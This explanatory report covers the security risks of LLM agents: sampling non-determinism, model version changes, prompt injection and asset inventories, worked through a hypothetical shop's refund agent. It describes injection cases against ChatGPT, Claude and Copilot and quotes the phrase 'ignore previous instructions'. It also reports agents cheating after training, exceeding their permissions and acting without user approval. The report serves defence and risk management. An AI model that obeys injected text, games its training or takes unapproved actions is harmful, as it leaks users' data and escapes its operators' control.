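# Managing the risks of AI systems whose behaviour varies and changes quickly

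## Why an AI system's behaviour varies and changes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies now run customer service, programming tools and office software on these models, and the resulting products differ from earlier software in two ways that matter to the people responsible for their safety. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, which engineers call non-determinism. The system also changes quickly, because the supplier may replace the model within weeks and the company using it keeps editing the instructions, tools and data around it. Managing the risk means deciding what failure rate is acceptable, measuring the actual rate, limiting the damage from failures, and checking again after each change.

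### From tokens to agents

The pieces of text, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text to draw the next token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand draws.

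The temperature setting controls how much chance enters each draw. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature (*T*) of 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" in practice means picking the most likely token every time (greedy decoding). *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) suggests a temperature at or near zero for finding themes across a dataset and a higher one for brainstorming.

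A language model alone only returns text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also act (send, buy, delete, run code). Ordinary software assembles the text the model reads: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, documents retrieved by search, notes from earlier conversations (the agent's memory) and a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

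A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles 1,000 customer e-mails a day. The agent has tools to look up orders, send replies and issue refunds, and a typical case takes ten steps. The model receives the e-mails in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. When such an attack makes an agent act for the attacker, it is also called agent hijacking.

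### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A manager who calls an AI agent unpredictable could be describing any of three problems, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Run-to-run variation is a difference in results when nothing has changed. For example, the agent refunds a broken kettle on one run and refuses on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give only 0.36. Consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. One of the two test sets simulates airline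 customer service, including refunds and cancellations, so it is close to the shop's situation. However, it has only 26 usable tasks, and the newest Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, is several releases old.

Input sensitivity means that a system's result changes when the request changes in a way that should not matter. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing, but an agent may handle one correctly and fail on the other. Rabanser and colleagues tested five paraphrases of every task and found large differences between models. Yet most of the same agents coped well when the testers made tools time out or return errors. A system with no run-to-run variation can still have this weakness, because two wordings are two different inputs.

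An AI system's behaviour can change over time through version changes or drift. A version change replaces or alters the model, instructions, tools or settings. Some version changes are announced and documented. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but its successor keeps deliberating at medium effort and above, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. In one coding product at high effort settings, Anthropic also saw the newer model start extra agents to review its own work, which the older one had not done on the same tasks. Other version changes are unannounced. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists silent model updates among the reasons why a repeated request can get a different answer. Drift is gradual and can happen without a version change. If the shop starts selling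 abroad, its customers will begin to ask about customs duties, and an agent that handled last year's e-mails well may do worse on these new questions.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

On many current models, developers can no longer set the temperature to zero to reduce the run-to-run variation that sampling causes. Anthropic's guide tells developers to omit the parameter, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists it as deprecated. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests that set a temperature and that DeepSeek's ignore the value. One reason, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, is that Gemini 3 models reason best at the default of 1.0, and a lower value may cause looping or worse answers.

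Where temperature zero is available, outputs still differ because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. It also reports that adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

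The order of additions depends on how busy the server is. To use its processors efficiently, a server groups requests from many users into a batch and computes them together. When the batch is large, each processor core can work out whole sums. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the last digit or two of the total. Users cannot see or control how many other users' requests are in the batch.

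The same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because the batch varies. Given exactly the same batch, the server returns exactly the same output. Many engineers had thought the cause was that cores running in parallel finish in a random order, and Willison (2025), a programmer who comments on AI, admitted to having believed this "like many others". *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines Lab, showed that this explanation misses the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit identical results, and generating text with a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

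A difference in the last digit matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, illustrate this with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then follows from "butter". Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise directly on four models. The noise was considerable for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, so it has little effect when one candidate for the next word has a probability near 1.

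Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

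Both birthplaces are correct, so that split did no harm, but other splits can. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition, always choosing the most likely token, under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9%. The competition has only 30 problems, which inflates the figure, but the spread almost vanished when the model ran with more precise 32-bit numbers, so the cause was rounding.

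Agents are more exposed than chatbots because the changed token may sit inside a tool call, altering what the tool returns and the rest of the task. Servers commonly save the computations for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them at the next step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this reuse in 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, with the server handling one request at a time to rule out batching effects. With reuse switched off, every repeat matched exactly. With it on, runs that used saved results diverged from runs that recomputed them in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the same small model ran in a compressed four-bit form. In a separate test on school mathematics, individual answers flipped between right and wrong with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so a system's average score can stay the same while its treatment of a particular customer changes.

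### The debate over deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab regards this variation as a bug that engineers should fix. A fix would help risk teams because, if output depends only on input, an investigator can replay an incident exactly, and any difference between yesterday's test results and today's must come from a real change. Model training benefits too. One of the lab's training runs collapsed partway through when the arithmetic in training and serving differed slightly. It ran smoothly when the arithmetic was bit-identical, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

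The fix makes the system slower. On a smaller model and one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. A request that needs deterministic output can also slow the other requests in its batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one request out of eleven needed it, but throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. Newer methods cause much less delay. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%, which it achieves by fixing the shape of the batch and leaving the arithmetic unchanged.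 If those figures hold up in production, lost speed will soon be a weak objection to the fix. Access will still be a problem for companies like the shop, which rent a model over the internet and cannot choose how the supplier's servers add numbers.

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of making a model's output identical on every run. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that forcing it to a single answer per prompt hides the rest, including rare dangerous outputs that appear only when a tester samples many times. They would rather have stable meaning and stable frequencies of each kind of outcome than identical bits. They are right to warn against testing with one greedy answer per prompt, but their argument is much weaker against deterministic arithmetic, which does not require greedy decoding. The LMSYS software accepts a random seed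 with each request at temperatures above zero, so a tester can draw a thousand different answers and still replay any one of them exactly.

The sceptics are still right that repeatable output can be unsafe. A deterministic agent will receive e-mails that nobody tested, and it may fail on them. It will also fail the same way each time it receives the same e-mail, so an attacker who finds wording that extracts a refund can expect it to work again. Rabanser and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own measurements, since an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user never intended.

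### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task has a 99% chance of going right, and one wrong step spoils the task. A 50-step task then has about a 61% chance of success (0.99⁵⁰). The shop's ten-step cases would each have about a 90.4% chance, so roughly 96 of the day's 1,000 cases would be spoiled. An agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right to complete 95% of 50-step tasks.

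Multiplying in this way assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. An agent's steps aren't independent, because each one depends on the results of earlier steps. If an agent averages one failure per 100 steps, its success rate on 50-step tasks can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the failures are distributed. It is 99% if all the failures occur in the same 1% of tasks, and 50% if no task has more than one failure. The 61% calculated by assuming independence is towards the pessimistic end of that range.

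The other assumptions are doubtful as well. A wrong step does not always ruin the task, and Google describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as checking its work along the way. But the error rate may rise as a task gets longer. *Determinism Injection* (Wensel, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, cites research by Guo and colleagues that the accuracy of a model working without tools collapses beyond a certain number of steps, though this evidence is second-hand. The calculation shows why a 1% error rate is not small. To estimate how often its agent fails, the shop has to run whole tasks and count the failures.

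### What security practice takes for granted

A conventional vulnerability report lists the steps that trigger a flaw. An engineer follows them to reproduce the flaw, writes a patch, follows them again to check that the flaw is gone, and adds them to the tests that run before each release. This routine depends on the system staying the same between report and repair, the same steps reproducing the flaw, and the fix lasting until someone edits the code. Some industries write this expectation into their rules. For example, Rabanser and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

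Ordinary software never met these conditions perfectly. Timing bugs come and go, and an updated library can reopen an old security hole. With the shop's agent, such exceptions are normal. If a fraudulent e-mail gets a refund on one run in 50, an engineer who replays it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the engineer does catch it and adds an instruction forbidding such refunds, a reworded e-mail may get past that instruction, and the next model may not follow it as the present one does. The refund tool, however, is ordinary code, so a spending cap inside it works the same way on every run, whatever text the model produces, and stays in place when the supplier changes the model.

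## Why reacting to known failures is not enough

In most companies, reproducing and patching a flaw is part of a longer cycle. The security team also adds a signature, a pattern that lets a filter recognise the same attack when it returns. Once a year, outside testers attack the system and list new flaws to fix. Patches and signatures are reactive controls, safeguards that a company builds or triggers after it knows of a particular failure. Every step of this cycle is less effective for an AI system.

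### Where the cycle breaks

A flaw that appears in only some runs is hard to reproduce. In 2025 outside researchers reported an e-mail that could make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an external website while going through the user's inbox. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked in 50% of tests, so an engineer replaying it would soon have seen it. Many attacks work less often. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so someone who tested once would usually have missed the flaw. By the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%.

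Repetition favours the attacker. The fraudulent e-mail works on one run in 50, so an engineer who replays it ten times will probably not see it work, but a fraudster who sends it 50 times has about a 64% chance of at least one refund. After the engineer writes a patch, ten clean replays are likely even if the patch did nothing.

Signatures fail because the same request can be worded in so many ways. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker only has to reword it. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a manager at the security firm NVISO, describes a team that tested its chatbot against known attacks before launch. Two days after launch, a user extracted the chatbot's secret instructions with a variation that was not in the test suite. Some companies put a second model in front of the agent to separate attacks from normal messages. OpenAI reports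 that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an e-mail to the shop might say that a manager approved the refund yesterday. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and only the shop's records can show that the claim is false.

The supplier can retrain the model to resist an attack, but training for one behaviour can change others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that some simulated computer tasks in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside that training. This wasn't a security patch, but patching a model by retraining relies on the same process, and the customer can't read the changed code to see what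 else is different.

A new safeguard around the model can have side effects too. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking or dangerous biology, a filter can pass it to an older model. Anthropic ran 1,100 attack attempts against the model in a browser with the prompt-injection safeguards switched off. Older models took over in about 16% of the attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The misuse filter may therefore have made the agent easier to hijack. But the rerouted attempts may just have contained the stronger attacks, and a separate benchmark found no such difference. With all safeguards on, none of the attacks worked.

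The pace of change affects yearly tests most. A company that tested its agent on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could have moved it to Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 by the end of July. Sometimes the supplier changes the model itself. When OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described new attacks on the company's browser agent, OpenAI had already given all users a model retrained to resist them. The update was good for users, but anyone who had just finished testing Atlas had tested a model that was no longer in use.

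### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack on databases that engineers know how to prevent. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever the customer types between the quotation marks in this command: find the orders where the e-mail address is '…'. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the address early, and the database will treat the rest as part of the command and may return everybody's orders.

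The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the text can become a command. This works for every input, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the code.

A language model has no such blank, because the shop's instructions and the customer's e-mail reach it in the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to give its instructions priority, or try to detect attacks. He thinks these techniques can make attacks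 harder, but they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage the confusion can do. The designer should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do. If the shop's agent can refund any order, the shop should plan as if any customer who writes the right e-mail can refund any order too.

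SQL injection also took a long time to go away, even though a complete remedy existed. According to David C, researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### Whether developers can solve it

AI developers said much the same in late 2025. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from that November, called prompt injection "far from" solved. A month later OpenAI compared it to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company instead tried to find and fix weaknesses before outsiders could use them, by training a model to attack its own agent.

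By the summer of 2026 the results had improved a lot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor and 16.5% against the most robust model from another company. Willison relays another test, commissioned by Anthropic, of "auto mode", a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions by the company's programming agent. None of the 720 attacks succeeded, and an Anthropic employee said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

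Willison wanted independent confirmation, but within three weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported some contrary evidence, an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so. As Willison later acknowledged, this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, since the model never obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. Rehberger's attack therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failed attacks, but the agent still ran an attacker's code.

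Scores like these also depend on which attacks the testers use. In September Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, more than double the July figure, after adding 670 attacks and changing which safeguards were on. Anthropic warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the optimists' claims about attack success rates are compatible with the pessimists' claim that prevention can't be guaranteed. Schneier on Security accepts both positions, calling prevention impossible "in the general case" while noting rapid progress in specific cases. A reader objected there that nobody has proved prevention impossible and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That could happen, and David C's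 argument is about current models. Fable 5.1 currently has the lowest attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. That is a very good result, but a parameterised query has a rate of zero however often the attacker tries.

### Less time to react

Reacting to known failures is getting harder in ordinary software as well. Google tracks the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can lower this average a lot, so it doesn't follow that most patches come too late.

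Other figures show that attackers exploit flaws much faster than defenders patch them. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. Rapid7 and Moody's probably counted different sets of flaws, but the gap between one week and 87 days is too large for that to explain.

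AI is one reason attackers now exploit flaws so quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), from a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes an August 2026 campaign that the security company GreyNoise had analysed. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents, which ran on a cheap model with freely downloadable weights, started from an empty workspace and made their first break-in in under four hours. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Even keeping a flaw secret until it is patched offers less protection than it did. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*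 (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpublished flaw from little more than a rumour of what it was about.

These figures are about conventional flaws, but the shop's agent runs on conventional software, including a mail server, an order database and dozens of code libraries. The shop can patch those itself, but if the weakness is in the model, the shop must wait for the supplier to fix it.

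### Is the risk new or inherited?

Many security professionals think that treating AI risks as new distracts from the real problem, which is that companies give AI systems too much access. Cosgrove (2026) takes this position in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. On this view, an agent that leaks customer records is like any other account with access to records it didn't need. The remedy is the decades-old principle of least privilege, which is to give each user and program only the access its job requires.

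There is good evidence for this view. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises more than 500,000 hours of breach investigations that Google's Mandiant division carried out in 2025. Mandiant judged that AI did not directly cause that year's breaches, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". NVISO cites an IBM survey from the same year in which 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a better model "in a tight box". He applies this even to the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, blaming disabled safety filters and weak network isolation.

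Unpredictability is also not new to security teams, who have always had to deal with people. ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* (2026) reports a talk by Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius, who wants companies to assess AI risk much as they assess human risk. OpenAI uses an example very similar to the shop example. A human support worker who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie or make threats. The employer expects some of them to succeed, so it uses software to cap the refunds and flag suspicious messages.

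In practice David C also recommends this, so the two sides disagree more about whether it is enough than about what to do. The statistics can't settle that disagreement. Mandiant's cases are from 2025, and counting how attackers get into companies in general doesn't measure how often agents fail at the companies that use them. IBM's 97% figure has no comparison group, and if nearly all organisations without a breach lacked the same controls, it would not be evidence that the missing controls caused the breaches.

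The comparison with staff also has an important limit. A trick that fools one support worker may fail on the next, and workers warn each other, but copies of an agent share the same weaknesses. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and it may work on every agent that reads it. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, keeps the comparison but concludes that risk managers need a more adversarial approach. That seems right, since a company can test an agent by trying to deceive it thousands of times, which few employers do to their staff.

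### Three incidents

Three documented cases at large AI companies help show the limits of ordinary controls. In each, outside researchers demonstrated a weakness and reported it.

An ordinary control fully closed the leak in Anthropic's Claude chat product. Claude can remember facts about a user and open web pages, so instructions on a hostile page might lead it to put those facts into a web address and open that address, which would send the facts to the site's owner. Anthropic had foreseen this and used conventional code to limit Claude to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. But as Willison explained in July 2026, the code also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out information one letter at a time, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed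 the permission to follow such links without having to retrain the model, and the new rule holds whatever text the model produces. This case supports the "inherited risk" view, though the first version of the control had a flaw that somebody had to go looking for.

The ChatGPT e-mail from 2025 is less clear-cut. An ordinary control, a list of approved destinations, would have stopped the employee's details from leaving, even in the half of runs where the e-mail fooled the model. But the user had asked for research that drew on every relevant source, and an agent that can visit only approved sites is much less useful for that. Least privilege doesn't help much, because the task was to read private e-mail. OpenAI didn't want to limit the agent to approved sites, so it chose a compromise. Its software is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and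 then either ask the user or block the transfer.

Microsoft's Copilot for Word is the hardest case for the conventional view. The researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could infect others. Copilot needed no excessive permission for this. It read a file the user had given it as source material and edited the file the user had asked it to edit, so an access check would not have blocked the attack. Treating files from outside as untrusted might slow the spread, but after the first infection the dangerous file comes from a colleague. Willison notes that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication and that no available mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

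Ordinary controls work when the attacker needs the agent to do something outside its job, but work badly when the harmful act looks the same as the job. At the shop, a cap will stop an enormous refund, but a fraudulent refund for one kettle looks just like an honest one. Three cases are too few to show which kind of attack is more common. Researchers also tend to publish what is novel, whereas Mandiant investigates the break-ins that companies suffer, which may partly explain why they see such different problems.

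### What reactive controls can still do

The shop should patch its conventional software faster than before, because a flaw in the refund tool or the mail server would let an attacker bypass the agent. It should also keep filters for known attacks, which cost little, catch people who copy published examples, and force other attackers to experiment. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs can give early warning. The yearly test is still worth its cost for logins, permissions, spending caps and request rate limits. NVISO notes that these layers around the model remain deterministic, so the old methods still work on them.

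When someone reports a new attack on the agent itself, the shop should still fix it and keep the e-mail as a test case for later versions. But the fix covers wordings close to the one reported, on the model running that day. The shop still won't know how many of tomorrow's 1,000 e-mails the agent will get wrong, and the fix can't recover a refund already sent. The shop has to decide beforehand how much it can afford to lose to such failures. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is more than the shop can tolerate.

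## Listing AI systems and setting limits on failure

Before a company can decide how much loss to accept from an AI system, it has to know that it runs the system and what the system can do. It therefore starts with an inventory that has one entry for each system. Security teams already keep such lists for laptops and software. For an agent, an entry like "support chatbot, bought in March" is not enough, because it leaves out what the agent can do.

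### What an inventory entry holds

An entry should describe everything that shapes what the agent does. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary of advice from the cyber security agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the parts of an agent as its language model, inputs, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and outputs. A company also needs to know who supplies the model, which instructions it runs on, who answers for it and when somebody last tested it. For the shop's support agent, the entry might look like this:

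| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's full version identifier, or "unknown" |
| Provider | The company that hosts the model, and its developer if different |
| Instructions | Version 14, edited 3 November |
| Data sources | Customer e-mails, order database, refund policy |
| Memory | Notes on each customer, kept for 90 days |
| Tools and permissions | Look up orders; send replies; refund up to $200; export customer records |
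| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Last test | 20 October, on version 13 of the instructions |

The last line shows why a test date needs version numbers beside it. Somebody edited the instructions two weeks after the test, so the results apply to an agent that the shop no longer runs. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a template for IT departments, recommends recording the exact model version for the same reason, and so the company can tell when the supplier is about to retire that version.

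The owner of an AI system should be a person. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) recommend that a human be responsible for whatever an AI system does, and that inventories include access keys, integrations and permissions. Their *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US standards institute NIST, gives that advice for AI tools that defend networks, but the advice makes just as much sense for an agent that pays refunds.

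Writing the entry can reveal a problem. In this example, nobody in customer service remembered the export tool, which a developer had added for a monthly report and never removed.

Entries also go out of date quickly. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* points out that an agent can get new instructions, another model, more tools or a wider audience without any formal change. It suggests asking each owner to confirm the entry at intervals that depend on how much the agent can do. The shop might do this monthly for the support agent and yearly for a tool that summarises meetings.

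### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a code library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. The contents fall into seven groups: the SBOM document, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. An AI system also needs an ordinary SBOM because it is software.

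For each model, the group asks for the version, the producer, the training methods, known limitations and a hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a company that downloads a model can check that nobody has swapped it. The shop rents its model, so it has no file to check. In such cases the group recommends writing "unknown", which at least marks where the supplier could change something without the shop noticing.

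The format suits agents less well because it has no named element for standing instructions, an agent's memory or an owner. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which would help a company judge the damage from a break-in, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may treat it differently. The group also warns that an SBOM does little for security until a company connects it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. The shop can attach an SBOM to its inventory entry, but it still has to add the permissions and the owner itself.

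Suppliers will leave some fields empty. The AI Agent Index, which documents 30 commercial and research agents, found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps concerned safety and how agents interact with other systems.

### Finding what nobody listed

An inventory that relies on people reporting their AI use will miss any use they leave out. For example, an employee may paste customer e-mails into a private chatbot account, or a team may build an agent in an afternoon with a feature of its office software.

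The best way to check an inventory is to compare it with records that somebody else keeps. judeper's *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)* does this for Microsoft's business platforms, which keep their own lists of agents. The comparison catches agents missing from the inventory, owners who have left the company, "decommissioned" agents that still respond, and agents whose model or data connections changed without anyone reconfirming the entry.

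Network logs can also help find AI systems missing from the inventory. Megas and colleagues suggest separating the traffic of AI tools from that of people and ordinary automated programs. If the accounts department sends data to a model supplier every day but has no AI system in the inventory, someone should ask why. Expense claims for AI subscriptions can point to unlisted systems, as can access keys that match no listed system.

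These methods won't find an employee using AI on a private phone. Megas and colleagues note that AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify, and when a vendor adds an AI feature to a product the company already uses, the traffic may go to the same place as before. Asking staff what they use, and promising not to punish honest answers, will probably reveal some of the AI use these methods miss.

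### From untrusted inputs to costly actions

Once the entry is complete, the shop can draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how they would do it and what they would gain. On the left of a page, the shop lists every source of text that an outsider can influence, and on the right, every action that costs money, reveals data or can't be undone.

Customer e-mails go on the left. So do the delivery notes in the order database, because customers type them, and the agent's memory, because e-mails can add to it. An e-mail on Monday might add the note "refunds for this customer are pre-approved", and a harmless-looking e-mail on Thursday could then trigger a refund. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) warns that tools, external data sources and memory can each introduce vulnerabilities.

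The shop lists the actions (refunds, replies and exports) on the right. It then draws a line from an input to an action wherever text from that input can reach the model while the model can take that action. Because the model processes all text in one stream, each input connects to each action unless ordinary software blocks the route. Three inputs and three actions make nine lines. For each line, the shop notes what an attacker would gain, which software check stands in the way and how much harm one successful attack would do.

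Some actions are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent leaks personal data if it looks up one customer's order and includes the address in a reply to another customer. A threat model that considers each tool separately would miss this risk.

The page should also include losses that no attacker caused. ASD (2026), citing an ABC News report, describes an August 2026 incident in which an AI assistant booking gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user had not approved either step.

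### What failures cost

The shop's agent handles 1,000 e-mails a day, which over 20 working days makes 20,000 conversations a month if each e-mail counts as one conversation. Suppose 1% of them carry an attack, or 200 a month, and 2% of attacks succeed. The expected loss is the number of attacks times the success rate times the cost of one success:

200 × 0.02 × $200 = $800 a month

That is four fraudulent refunds, each at the $200 limit. The shop might well accept this loss, as it accepts some shoplifting in a physical store. Mistakes that involve no fraud could cost more. If the agent wrongly refunds $200 in one of every thousand of the other 19,800 conversations, the shop loses $3,960.

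Now suppose that one export of the customer records costs $500,000 in investigation, notification, legal claims and lost business. With the same success rate, the calculation is

200 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $2,000,000 a month

This assumes four exports every month, but the shop would switch the agent off after discovering the first, so it is not a forecast. The time until the first export is more informative. At a 2% success rate, the first export takes 50 attacks on average, or about a week, and the chance of at least one export in the first month is 98%.

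The 2% figure is also borrowed, and the actual rate may differ between e-mails asking for a refund and e-mails asking for the whole customer database. The model may refuse the database request more often because it looks stranger, but the records are also worth more effort to an attacker. The shop therefore has to measure the two rates separately.

### Why limits belong to actions

Both calculations use the same model and success rate, but the refunds would be a nuisance, while the export could close the business. A single limit for the model can't fit both, because a limit strict enough for exports would rule out refunds that the shop can easily afford, and one loose enough for refunds would permit the export.

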